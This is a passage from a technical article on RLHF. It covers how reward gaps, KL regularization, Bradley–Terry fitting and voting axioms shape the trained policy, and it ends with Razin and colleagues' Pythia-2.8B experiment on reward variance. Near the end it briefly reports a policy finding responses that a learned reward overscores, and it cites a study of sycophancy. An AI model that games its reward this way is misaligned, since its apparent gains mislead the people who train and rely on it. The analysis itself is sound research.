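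The ranking does impose some limits. The average of the density ratios, weighted by the reference probabilities, is always one. The top response must therefore have a ratio above one and the bottom response a ratio below one. In the example, this gives the following ranges:

| Response | Reference probability | Possible probability after training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | between 0.05 and 1 |
| B | 0.15 | between 0 and 0.75 |
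| C | 0.80 | between 0 and 0.80 |

A's probability can come as close to either end of its range as the developer likes, but it can't reach them. The developer can give A any probability within the range by dividing the rest between B and C almost in their old proportions, shifted slightly towards B. Pairwise majority consistency therefore guarantees that training will make A more common, but training may barely change A's probability or raise it almost to 1.

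Pareto optimality alone requires only that B have a higher ratio than C, so A could have any probability between 0 and 1.

Halpern and colleagues show that an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit orders the density ratios by each response's total wins. On the five ballots, B would then have the highest ratio and gain proportionally most, by an amount that depends on the gaps between the fitted rewards.

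#### Best-of-*n* as one choice of gaps

Best-of-*n* sampling changes the policy without using the size of any reward gap. It draws *n* responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward, so only the ranking matters. With *n* = 4 in the example, it returns A if at least one draw is A, which has probability 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. It returns C only if all four draws are C, which happens 41% of the time, and it returns B the remaining 40% of the time. All three rewards in the earlier table give these same probabilities.

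KL-regularized training with β = 1 would produce this policy from rewards of about 1.98, 1.66 and 0. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, place best-of-n sampling and KL-regularized training in a common class of policies that multiply the reference probabilities by a non-decreasing function of the reward. The function may vary from prompt to prompt. They also note that expected reward depends on more than the ranking, which is the mismatch behind the three-reward example.

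When rewards vary continuously, Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, find the exact condition under which the two methods agree. Let *u* be the share of reference responses that score no higher than a given response. In the notation used here, the reward of that response must be

$$r = b + \beta (n-1) \ln u,$$

where *b* is any constant. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) likewise describes best-of-*n* as an exponential tilt on the logarithm of a response's rank rather than on its raw score. The ranking and the reference policy determine *u*, but the developer has to choose *n*. Best-of-4 and best-of-64 use the same ranking and move the policy by very different amounts.

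#### Rewards confined to an interval

The result above assumes that rewards can take any value. If a reward model's output always lies between 0 and 1, training can multiply the odds between two responses by at most *e*^(1/β). In the example, this means A can rise from 5% to at most 12.5% when β = 1. Lowering β raises this limit.

Such a bound can also change which response wins. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) gives an example with three agents that repeatedly adjust their policies while observing one another. One agent has a quarter of the influence and prefers the first of three responses to the second by a gap of 6. The other two share the remaining influence and prefer the second response to the first by a gap of 1.

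When the rule adds up the rewards, the first response wins by 1.5 to 0.75. When it uses only the probability of winning a comparison, the strong preference can't count for more than a probability of 1. It then adds at most 0.125 to the neutral level, while the two mild preferences add 0.17, so the second response wins.

### Changes of scale that leave the policy alone

Some changes to the reward have no effect on the optimal policy. Suppose that a developer trains on *r* with coefficient β, and then on *r*′ with coefficient β′. The log-odds identity shows that the two policies agree on a prompt exactly when

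$$\frac{r'(x,y) - r'(x,z)}{\beta'} = \frac{r(x,y) - r(x,z)}{\beta}$$

for every pair of responses *y* and *z* to that prompt. Solving for *r*′ gives

$$r'(x,y) = \frac{\beta'}{\beta}\, r(x,y) + c(x),$$

where *c*(*x*) can be any function of the prompt. Three cases follow from this equation.

Adding a constant to all the rewards on one prompt never changes π\*, as Rafailov and colleagues prove, because the formula for π\* normalizes separately for each prompt. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves* considers a different calculation, in which one exponential tilt covers a pool of prompt–response pairs. There, adding 100 to all the rewards on one prompt would shift weight towards it from all the others. This doesn't happen in standard training, which holds the mix of prompts fixed.

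Multiplying every reward by the same number leaves the probabilities unchanged only if the developer also multiplies β by that number. If the rewards become 20, 10 and 0 while β stays at 1, A's probability rises from 23% to 99.99%.

When all prompts share one β, multiplying rewards by a factor that varies from prompt to prompt changes the policy on some of them. If the rewards on prompt *x* are multiplied by *a*(*x*), the effect on that prompt is the same as replacing β with β/*a*(*x*). The developer can retune β to cancel one value of *a*(*x*), but the policy will still change on every prompt with a different value. The only exception is a prompt on which every response has the same reward, because its reward gaps stay at zero.

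### Prompts that share a KL budget

With a fixed β, the reward gaps on one prompt don't affect the optimal policy on another. They can when a developer adjusts β to hold the average KL divergence at a chosen level. Balasundaram and Rameshwar state the training problem in this form, as maximizing expected reward under a limit on the divergence. On every prompt, the optimal policy then moves away from the reference until a little more divergence would add reward at a rate of β per unit of divergence.

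Suppose two prompts each have the five ballots and reference probabilities of the example. At first, both have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1. Training raises A's probability to 23% on both prompts, with a KL divergence of 0.27 on each.

Now multiply the rewards on the second prompt by three. This changes no ranking on either prompt. To keep the average divergence at 0.27, the developer has to raise β to about 2.32:

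| | Rewards for A, B, C | Probability of A | KL divergence | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, either prompt | 2, 1, 0 | 23% | 0.27 | 50% |
| After, first prompt | 2, 1, 0 | 10% | 0.04 | 7% |
| After, second prompt | 6, 3, 0 | 33% | 0.51 | 93% |

The second prompt now uses almost the whole budget. On the first prompt, the probability of A falls from 23% to 10%, although the ballots and rewards for that prompt haven't changed.

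For small gaps, the divergence of the optimal policy is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\mathrm{ref}}(r)}{2\beta^2},$$

where the numerator is the variance of the rewards over responses from the reference policy. Tripling every gap on a prompt therefore multiplies its divergence by about nine. In the example the second prompt uses 14 times as much as the first, because the gaps are too large for the approximation to be exact.

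Larger reward gaps can raise the divergence only to −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, which is its value when the model always gives A. With β = 1, rewards of 200, 100 and 0 would put the divergence almost exactly at this limit.

These differences between prompts may exist because annotators care more about a correct medical answer than about a necklace, and a developer may want to use more of the budget on the medical prompt. But a learned reward could satisfy the axioms with the larger gaps on either prompt, so satisfying them is no evidence that the budget has gone to the right prompt.

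Gui and colleagues remove the differences by replacing each reward with its quantile, the share of reference responses to the same prompt that score no higher. If rewards vary continuously, the transformed rewards have the same distribution between 0 and 1 for every prompt, so a shared β produces the same divergence for each. They prove that the resulting policy has the highest possible win rate against the reference model for a given divergence, where the win rate is the chance that the policy's response scores at least as high as one from the reference.

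In the continuous case, best-of-*n* also has the same divergence on every prompt, ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. For *n* = 8, this is 1.20, and the win rate is 8/9 on every prompt. With both methods, the divergence is the same whether a prompt's responses are almost equally good or the best one is far better than the rest. This choice of scale is defensible, but the ballots don't determine it.

### When the ranking is enough

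As β grows without limit, *e*^(*r*/β) approaches 1 for every response, so the optimal policy approaches the reference policy. In the limit, neither the size of the reward gaps nor the ranking of responses by reward affects the optimal policy.

As β falls towards zero, the ranking becomes sufficient. If A leads every other response by at least *g*, and the reference policy gives A with probability *p*, the odds against A after training are at most

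$$\frac{1-p}{p}\, e^{-g/\beta}.$$

For any positive *g*, this bound goes to zero as β does. In this limit, every reward that ranks A first leads to the same model, which always answers with A, so Condorcet consistency fully determines the trained policy on the example prompt.

The speed of the approach still depends on the gaps. This table gives the probability of A:

| β | Rewards 2, 1, 0 | Rewards 2, 1.9, 0 | Rewards 5, 1, 0 |
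|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6% | 6% | 8% |
| 1 | 23% | 17% | 86% |
| 0.1 | 99.99% | 48% | over 99.99% |
| 0.01 | over 99.99% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |

At β = 0.1, two of the rewards produce probabilities that have nearly reached the limit, while the reward with a gap of 0.1 between A and B still makes B slightly more likely than A.

For a fixed reward, a small enough β will bring A as close to certainty as desired. But if the developer fixes β first, some rewards will pass the axioms with gaps so small that the model hardly moves from the reference. No value of β makes the ranking sufficient for every reward that passes, so the developer would also need a minimum gap relative to β. In the example, a lead of 7.6 times β guarantees A a probability of at least 99%.

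A single response may need a far larger reward lead because, as Zhao points out, a language model can give a whole sequence an extremely small probability. Suppose a response has 200 tokens (word pieces), each with a reference probability of one-half. The reference probability of the whole response is then 2⁻²⁰⁰, and the bound guarantees it a probability of 50% only if its reward exceeds that of every alternative by about 139β.

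A very small β also magnifies the effect of small errors in the reward. Halpern and colleagues warn that under weak regularization even a small reward gap can shift a large amount of probability. As β approaches zero, only the ranking matters, so if the reward model mistakenly puts B ahead of A by 0.01, the limiting policy always answers with B.

The limit is different when answers tie for the highest reward. If A and B both have a reward of 1 and C has 0, the optimal policy in that limit never gives C and keeps A and B in their reference proportions, at 25% and 75%. Such ties are common when a program marks each answer right or wrong.

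*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real model may not reach this limit. A network that can't represent the ideal mixture of correct answers may easily learn to repeat one of them. When β is small, even a slight advantage in average reward outweighs closeness to the reference policy, so training would favour the model that repeats one answer. If this qualitative prediction is right, the optimal-policy formula overstates how much variety remains when β is very small.

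## What sets the scale when a reward is fitted to disagreeing annotators

The optimal policy depends on the reward gaps divided by β. The axioms do not determine the size of these gaps, but fitting a reward does. Under the standard method, their size depends mainly on how the annotators' votes split, although on some data the votes do not limit the gaps and the training settings determine their size.

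### From a vote to a gap

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that an annotator prefers *y* to *z* with probability

$$\Lambda\big(r(y)-r(z)\big), \qquad \Lambda(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Λ is the logistic function. Take two responses, and let a share *p* of the annotators prefer the first. If the first response leads by a gap *g*, the average loss is −*p* ln Λ(*g*) − (1 − *p*) ln Λ(−*g*), and its derivative is Λ(*g*) − *p*. The loss is therefore lowest when the model predicts the actual vote share, which happens at

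$$g = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The reward gap between two responses is the log-odds of the vote. A 3 to 2 vote gives 0.41, a 4 to 1 vote gives 1.39, and a 99 to 1 vote gives 4.60. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the other by the odds of the vote, which are 1.5, 4 and 99 in these cases.

The reward gap changes slowly near an even split and quickly near unanimity. Among 100 annotators, moving from 50 votes to 51 adds 0.04 to the gap, while moving from 98 to 99 adds 0.70. The hundredth vote makes the gap infinite. A careless vote therefore changes the gap far more on a lopsided pair than on a close one. The vote share also may not measure how strongly anyone prefers the response.

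### Why the ranking follows total wins

With more than two responses, each reward enters several comparisons and the fit usually can't match every vote share. Suppose that each response can take any reward and every pair counts equally. Write *p*(*y* ≻ *z*) for the share who prefer *y* to *z*. The derivative for each pair is the predicted share minus the actual share, as before, so at a finite minimum every response *y* satisfies

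$$\sum_{z \neq y} \Lambda\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) \;=\; \sum_{z \neq y} p(y \succ z).$$

The right side is the Borda score of *y*, its total wins divided by the number of annotators. The left side is the score the fitted reward predicts. The fitted reward can mispredict individual pairs, but its predicted total for each response must match the actual total.

The ranking follows in two lines. Add ½ to both sides, which is Λ(0), the predicted result of *y* against itself. The left side becomes *S*(*r*(*y*)), where

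$$S(t) = \sum_{z} \Lambda\big(t-r(z)\big)$$

is the same function for every response. It is strictly increasing, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. According to Halpern and colleagues, Zermelo already had the equation for the totals, and several authors rediscovered it before anyone applied it to language models. They state the theorem for a "finite-valued minimizer", a condition that becomes important below. In their version, the score counts each opponent in proportion to how often the developer samples it for comparison, so the sampling procedure also affects the gaps.

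The five-annotator profile has Borda scores of 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. Setting C's reward to zero, the solution is about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B:

| Pair | Share of votes | Fitted gap | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | −0.31 | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 1.24 | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 1.55 | 82% |

The fitted reward ranks B first, which violates Condorcet consistency. Its predictions are wrong on all three pairs, but A's two predicted shares add up to 120%, the same total as its two actual shares.

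In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) use the same profile with three colours in place of the responses. Assuming a negligible KL penalty, they conclude that RLHF would return the colour corresponding to B. The outcome is less clear with a substantial penalty. At β = 1 and the earlier reference probabilities of 5%, 15% and 80%, the fitted rewards lead to probabilities of 10% for A, 42% for B and 48% for C, so C is still the most likely answer.

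Adding C, which no annotator ranks first, also changes which of A and B leads. If the annotators had compared only A and B, A would lead by 0.41. With C included, B leads by 0.31.

Since the equations contain only the Borda scores, two profiles with the same scores get the same rewards. Suppose two annotators rank the responses B, A, C, two rank them A, B, C, and one ranks them C, B, A. B again wins seven comparisons, A six and C two, so the fit again gives 1.55, 1.24 and 0. But here a 3 to 2 majority prefers B to A, and the fitted reward predicts all three vote shares to within three percentage points. For the original profile, it was wrong by about 18 points on every pair. A developer who looks only at the fitted gaps can't tell how well the reward describes the votes.

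### The choice of link function

The logistic function is one of many functions, called link functions, that could convert gaps to vote shares. A link function must be increasing and give an even split when the gap is zero. Halpern and colleagues explain that each link corresponds to an assumption about the noise in people's judgments. If the noise follows the normal curve, the predicted share is Φ(*g*), the area under the standard normal curve to the left of *g*. A simpler link is linear, with a predicted share of (1 + *g*)/2 for gaps between −1 and 1.

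These links turn the same two votes into different gaps:

| Link | Gap at 60% | Gap at 99% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.41 | 4.60 | 11.3 |
| Normal | 0.25 | 2.33 | 9.2 |
| Linear | 0.20 | 0.98 | 4.9 |

Adjusting β removes a common factor from the reward gaps, but the ratios between gaps also differ from link to link. Suppose one prompt has a 60% vote and another has a 99% vote, and the developer sets β for each link so that training multiplies the odds on the first prompt by 1.5. Training then multiplies the odds on the second prompt by 99 with the logistic link, 41 with the normal link and 7 with the linear one. The link also determines whether a unanimous vote requires an infinite gap, since with the linear link a gap of 1 is enough.

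With the normal link, the best fit to the five ballots is about 0.75 for A, 0.97 for B and 0 for C. B still comes first, but its lead over A is 29% of A's lead over C, compared with 25% under the logistic link. The Borda proof doesn't carry over to the normal link, because the weight of each vote in the equations depends on the gap, so the fit no longer depends on the totals alone.

Assuming the wrong link can hurt performance. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) reports experiments on two control tasks in which the simulated preferences followed a linear link, while most of the algorithms assumed a logistic one. Most of those algorithms performed significantly worse than when their assumption was right. The size of the effect may not transfer to language models, which the experiments did not include.

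*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example in which the way votes are summarized decides which of two groups of responses looks better. Each group has two responses. One response in the first group beats one in the second with 98% of the votes, but the first group loses the other three contests between the groups. Averaging the log-odds of the votes puts the first group ahead because of that one lopsided win. A Bradley–Terry fit gives the first group the lower average reward because it matches win rates, and a 98% win rate is only 48 percentage points above an even split.

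Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows that a developer can avoid choosing a link if a single reward and a single link lie behind all the votes. Suppose that A beats B and B beats C by the same share. The two gaps must then be equal, so A's lead over C is twice as large, and the vote between A and C gives the share that a doubled gap produces. Enough triples of this kind determine all the gaps up to a single constant factor. Kallus's target is the policy with the highest reward for a given KL budget, which does not depend on that constant.

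Even this, the best case for reading cardinal information off a set of votes, fails for the five annotators. A beats both B and C by the same 60%, so under any strictly increasing link, A's reward would have to exceed theirs by the same amount, and B and C would be tied. But all five annotators prefer B to C, so no reward with such a link can reproduce these votes.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give the general condition. The link function converts each vote share into a reward gap between two responses, and a reward can match the votes only if these gaps sum to zero around every loop of responses. In their example, three responses beat one another in a circle, each with two-thirds of the votes. The logistic link converts each of these vote shares into a gap of ln 2, so the gaps sum to 3 ln 2 instead of zero. When annotators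 disagree in this way, no reward can match all the votes, and the loss function determines how the fitted gaps compromise between them.

### Relabelling by majority

Changing the votes before fitting can restore Condorcet consistency. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) replace all the votes on each pair with a single label for the majority winner, then run the usual Bradley–Terry fit. Every *p*(*y* ≻ *z*) becomes 0 or 1, so the right side of the equation for the totals becomes the Copeland score of *y*, its number of majority wins. By the same argument as before, the fitted reward should rank responses by this score, with A first in the five-annotator example. Such a ranking satisfies Pareto optimality, majority consistency, Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency.

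Developers already do something close to this. Halpern and colleagues write that many prominent systems reduce the votes to majority labels and treat the rest as noise. Xiao and his co-authors add that if only one person labels each pair, the labels are already 0 or 1, so the ordinary fit and the relabelled one are the same. They offer this to explain why RLHF works well despite the negative theorems.

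The loss has no minimum on such labels. If a reward agrees with all the majority labels, every gap is positive, and doubling the reward doubles every gap. Each term ln(1 + *e*^(−gap)) therefore gets smaller. Repeated doubling keeps lowering the loss toward zero without reaching it.

The equation for the totals shows the same problem. A beats two rivals, so the fitted reward would have to satisfy

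$$\Lambda\big(r(A)-r(B)\big) + \Lambda\big(r(A)-r(C)\big) = 2.$$

Each term on the left is less than 1 for any finite gap, so no finite reward is a solution. The same happens with any number of responses whenever one of them is a Condorcet winner, because its predicted wins always add up to less than its actual wins. Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency impose requirements only when there is a Condorcet winner, and in those cases the relabelled loss has no finite minimum.

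Xiao and colleagues' proof sets the derivatives of the loss to zero without checking that any finite reward does this. As written, it therefore covers profiles with a finite minimum, such as a majority cycle through all the responses, where the two Condorcet axioms impose no requirement. In a later proof about individual voters, the same paper replaces preferences held with certainty by a probability of 1 − ε and lets ε shrink. The same replacement would work here, and ε would then set the size of the reward gaps.

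A finite best fit exists only if a chain of wins leads from every competitor to every other, a long-known condition that Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, credits to Zermelo. The original ballots meet this condition even though they all rank B over C, because C beats A on two ballots and A beats B on three. Majority relabelling deletes the two votes for C over A, which leaves C with no wins, so the condition fails. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* uses the graph of wins to work out which parts of a fit survive when the full solution doesn't exist.

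In the earlier example, majorities prefer D to E, E to F, F to D, and G to all three. The relabelled fit gives D, E and F equal rewards, while G's lead over them grows without limit.

Relabelling also discards information about the relative sizes of the gaps. Rewards of 2*t*, *t* and 0 for A, B and C drive the loss to zero as *t* grows, and so do rewards of *t*², *t* and 0. In the second case, the ratio of A's lead over B to B's lead over C grows without limit. The majority labels give no reason to prefer either pattern, because relabelling turns a 3 to 2 vote and a 5 to 0 vote into the same label.

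### Penalties, priors and stopping times

In practice training does return finite rewards, so something other than the labels must hold them down. A common choice is a penalty on large values. For two responses and one majority label, add λ*g*²/2 to the loss, where λ is a positive number that the developer picks. The minimum then satisfies

$$\lambda g = \frac{1}{1+e^{g}}.$$

For the same label, the gap is about 1.6 with λ = 0.1 and about 3.4 with λ = 0.01. At β = 1, training multiplies the odds by 5 in the first case and by 29 in the second.

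Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, penalize the squared rewards to guarantee that the fit has a solution. They show that the penalty adds a term proportional to *r*(*y*) to the predicted wins of each response. The function *S* in the Borda proof gains a term λ*t*, which is also increasing, so the ranking argument still holds. With majority labels and any λ above zero, the fit therefore has a finite solution and ranks the responses by Copeland score, which repairs Xiao and colleagues' result.

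The repaired ranking holds for every λ, and the gaps vary with it. The next table fits the three majority labels from the five-annotator profile with a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared rewards. The last three columns give the optimal policy at β = 1 with the usual reference probabilities:

| λ | Gap A–B | Gap B–C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 13% | 22% | 65% |
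| 0.1 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 50% | 26% | 24% |
| 0.01 | 3.39 | 3.39 | 89% | 9% | 2% |

All three rewards satisfy every axiom that Xiao and colleagues set out to restore. One leads to a model that usually gives the clumsy answer C, and another to a model that almost always gives A. The ballots don't determine which λ is right. The penalty also makes the two gaps equal, so B's reward is exactly halfway between those of A and C, although two annotators prefer B to A and none prefers C to B.

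Newman instead favours a prior probability distribution over the rewards. He assumes that before any comparisons, a competitor's chance of beating an average opponent is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to giving each response one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an opponent with a reward of zero. Two responses with a unanimous vote of five then get a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2. If a developer first reduces the five votes to one majority label, the gap falls to about 1.1. The prior has a better justification than an arbitrary λ, but the gap depends on whether five agreeing people count as five pieces of evidence or as one.

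These choices hardly matter if only the ranking is needed. Yan (2014), in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails*, studied fits that perturb the data by a small amount ε so that a solution exists, and found in numerical tests that the ranking was robust to different values of ε. The gaps between rewards are not. For example, adding ε wins to each side of a 5 to 0 vote gives a gap of ln((5 + ε)/ε), which is 3.9 for ε = 0.1 and 6.2 for ε = 0.01.

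Some developers may use no explicit penalty and instead stop training early. With two responses and one label, suppose that gradient descent takes small steps from a gap of zero, and let *t* be the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The gap then follows *e^g* + *g* = 1 + *t*. It reaches 2.2 at *t* = 10, 4.6 at *t* = 100 and 6.9 at *t* = 1,000. The gap grows ever more slowly but without limit, so the stopping time determines the scale, as λ does when there is a penalty. The reward model's accuracy on this pair is perfect from the first step onwards, so it can't be used to decide when to stop.

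*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats this growth as a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models, whose predicted probabilities drift towards 1. The paper adds a KL term to the reward model's training loss, separate from the penalty on the policy, and proves that this term rules out solutions at infinity. The term's coefficient again affects how large the gaps become.

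### Disputed comparisons as a limit on the reward

Before relabelling, the dissenting votes penalized large reward gaps. If A beats B by 3 votes to 2 and *g* is A's reward minus B's, the average loss is 0.6 ln(1 + *e*^(−*g*)) from the majority plus 0.4 ln(1 + *e^g*) from the minority. The second term grows almost in proportion to *g*. At a gap of 5, the average loss is 2.0, about three times its minimum of 0.67. If a majority label replaces the five votes, the loss at the same gap is only 0.007.

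Hollender and Kraiczy generalize this to linear rewards. Each disputed comparison penalizes a large reward difference along the line joining the two responses in feature space. If these lines span the space, the penalties together impose an "implicit norm constraint", a limit on the size of the parameter vector θ.

For a linear reward, opposing votes on different pairs can also set the scale. Suppose that length is the only feature, that the two responses to each prompt differ in length by one unit, and that annotators unanimously prefer the longer response on 60% of prompts and the shorter one on the rest. The fitted weight on length is then ln 1.5, or about 0.41. This is probably part of why real reward models stay finite when each pair has only one label. The effect weakens as the model gains enough features to tell the two kinds of prompt apart, because it can then fit every label and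 keep widening the reward gaps.

Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit on θ to a finite budget. Comparisons that are common, or whose two responses lie far apart, contribute more to the loss, so they have more influence over how the fit divides this budget among the features. Their example has a single voter and three responses, *a* = (1, 0), *b* = (0, 0) and *c* = (−δ, δ), with δ tiny. The voter cares mostly about the second feature and slightly about the first, and ranks the responses *a*, *c*, *b*. When θ is restricted to length one, the best fit points almost entirely along the first feature, because that widens the large reward gap between *a* and the other two. It therefore gives *c* a slightly lower reward than *b*, although the voter prefers *c*. Without the restriction, a longer θ could have matched the voter's full ranking.

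The same mechanism causes the Pareto failure in Ge and colleagues' example with the near-copies, where disagreement between two blocks of voters limits the scale of the reward.

Polynomial rewards of bounded degree don't fix this. Hollender and Kraiczy show that, for any degree *d*, three voters and two features are enough to violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. Their construction uses *d*(*d* + 1) + 2 responses, and the voters split 2 to 1 on every pair except one. The responses are placed so that exactly one polynomial of the allowed degree, up to a constant, produces the reward gaps that best fit the disputed votes. That polynomial reverses the order of the two responses on which everyone agrees. These two are so close together that reversing them adds almost nothing to the loss.

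They prove a similar Pareto failure for small neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and rise linearly above it. For every width of two or more, the failure occurs under some finite bound on the parameters. The number of responses in the construction grows with the cube of the width.

Both results fix the model first and then choose responses on which it fails Pareto optimality. If a finite set of distinct responses is fixed first, a polynomial of high enough degree can assign them any combination of rewards. By the Borda theorem, a finite Bradley–Terry minimum then satisfies Pareto optimality. The results therefore show that no fixed amount of flexibility guarantees Pareto optimality, but not that a large reward model would violate it on ordinary data.

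Hollender and Kraiczy also try to fix the problem by choosing which responses to compare. If the directions between compared responses are spread uniformly and all the distances are equal, no direction gets extra influence over the budget. Under some further assumptions, a linear fit then satisfies Pareto optimality, even for responses outside the training data, but it can still violate pairwise majority consistency.

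## Training runs with rewards that agree on the ranking

Real training runs often stop after a few passes over the prompts, before the model reaches the optimal policy, so how quickly a reward moves the model also matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly testing whether the reward gaps affect this speed. Razin, Wang and colleagues trained one language model on two rewards that rank every pair of responses identically but separate them by different amounts.

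### Accuracy and variance

Developers mostly judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks correctly. For a single prompt and a ground-truth reward *r*_G, accuracy is

$$\mathrm{acc}(r) = \Pr\big[\operatorname{sign}(r(y)-r(z)) = \operatorname{sign}(r_G(y)-r_G(z))\big],$$

where *y* and *z* are a randomly chosen pair of responses. An increasing transformation of *r* leaves its accuracy unchanged. If the annotators' majority preferences form a ranking and we treat that ranking as the ground truth, an accuracy of 100% is the same thing as pairwise majority consistency. A reward with perfect accuracy on the five-annotator profile therefore passes all four axioms.

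Reward variance measures how far apart the rewards are for responses that the policy is likely to give:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-r(z))^2\big].$$

The variance of the reward is half the average squared gap between the rewards of two responses drawn independently from the policy. Halving every gap divides the variance by four but doesn't change the accuracy.

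### Why a low variance slows training

Suppose the policy has one adjustable number, or logit, for each response, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. If *V* is the policy's average reward, the slope of *V* with respect to the logit of *y* is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big).$$

The squared slopes add up to at most the reward variance, because π(*y*)² is never larger than π(*y*). When the variance is small, every slope is small, so the objective is nearly flat. The KL penalty has no slope at the start of training, because the policy still equals the reference, where the divergence is at its minimum.

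The three rewards from the earlier example, with reference probabilities of 5%, 15% and 80%, give these starting values:

| Rewards for A, B, C | Average reward | Variance | Slope for A | Slope for B | Slope for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.11 | −0.20 |
| 2, 1.9, 0 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.23 | −0.31 |
| 5, 1, 0 | 0.40 | 1.24 | 0.23 | 0.09 | −0.32 |

All three rewards rank A first, and the optimal policy for each raises A's odds against B. But in the first two rows those odds fall when training begins, because B starts out three times as likely as A and has a larger slope. Only the third reward raises them from the first step.

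A small slope at the start doesn't prove that training is slow, since the slope could grow quickly. Razin and colleagues rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective also shrink with the variance. For rewards between −1 and 1, the time that training needs to raise the average reward on a prompt by γ is at least

$$t_\gamma \ge \frac{\min\{1-e^{-\gamma/9},\; 1-e^{-7/(3\beta)}\}}{8L^2J^2}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(x,y)]\Big)^{-1/3}.$$

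*L* is the maximum length of a response in tokens, and *J* bounds how sensitive the network's logits are to its parameters during the run. The theorem's lower limit on training time applies to progress on any reward, including the ground truth, even though training uses only *r*. If *J* stays the same, multiplying all the gaps by 0.001 divides the variance by a million and makes the minimum time 100 times longer. Because the theorem gives only a lower limit, a high variance does not guarantee fast progress.

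### Perfect accuracy with arbitrarily slow training

For a policy with a separate logit for each response, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward can make training as slow as one likes. Choose a large number *T* and place all the rewards for a prompt between 0 and 1/*T*, in the correct order. The variance is then at most 1/*T*², and the time to improve by γ is at least

$$2\,|S|\,\big(1-e^{-\gamma/2}\big)\,T,$$

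where |*S*| is the number of training prompts. The construction works for any order of the responses, so it applies to whatever ranking a voting rule produces.

A very inaccurate reward can do much better. Suppose it assigns 1 to a response whose true reward exceeds the starting average by more than γ, and assigns values close to 0, in the wrong order, to every other response. With 100 possible responses, this reward may rank at most 2% of pairs correctly. If β is small enough, training still raises the true average by γ within a time roughly proportional to one over the good response's starting probability.

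These theorems concern the speed of training, which can differ even when the optimal policy is the same. The lower bound still holds at β = 0, where all rewards that rank the same response first have the same optimal policy. Dividing both the rewards and β by ten also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but training takes ten times as long in the idealized form that the proofs use, with infinitely small steps and exact gradients.

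### The experiment with Pythia-2.8B

Razin and colleagues needed a known ground truth, so they simulated one with ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model. They used it to relabel UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with responses to compare, and kept 8,284 prompts for reinforcement learning. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a language model they had already fine-tuned on example answers.

The first of the two perfectly accurate rewards was ArmoRM itself. They made the other by multiplying ArmoRM's rewards by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This uses the freedom that the axioms leave to apply a different increasing function on each prompt. For comparison, they trained five Bradley–Terry reward models on pairs that ArmoRM had labelled, and varied the share of prompts whose pairs came from Pythia itself instead of UltraFeedback:

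| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% Pythia pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Learned, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Learned, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth, less separation | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

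Each reward was rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over 5,000 sampled responses, ten for each of 500 prompts. The reported variances still differ because they measure only the spread among responses to the same prompt. For the ground-truth reward, this spread accounts for about a quarter of the total variance, and the rest comes from differences between prompts. Those differences don't affect the optimal policy, but with this normalization they change the size of every reward gap between responses to the same prompt.

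Razin and colleagues trained with RLOO, which samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. This experiment used two responses per prompt, so the reward's contribution to an update is proportional to the gap between the two rewards. They repeated each six-epoch run three times.

Training on the perfectly accurate reward with less separation raised the ground-truth reward significantly more slowly than training on the less accurate learned rewards. In the first couple of epochs, one of the learned rewards even did better than training on the ground truth directly. With longer training on a learned reward, the ground-truth reward stopped rising sooner and could fall, because the policy found responses that the learned reward scored too highly. Razin and colleagues discuss how each of the two perfect rewards compares with the learned ones,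 but not with each other, so readers have to estimate the difference between the two from a plot.

#### How far variance explains the results

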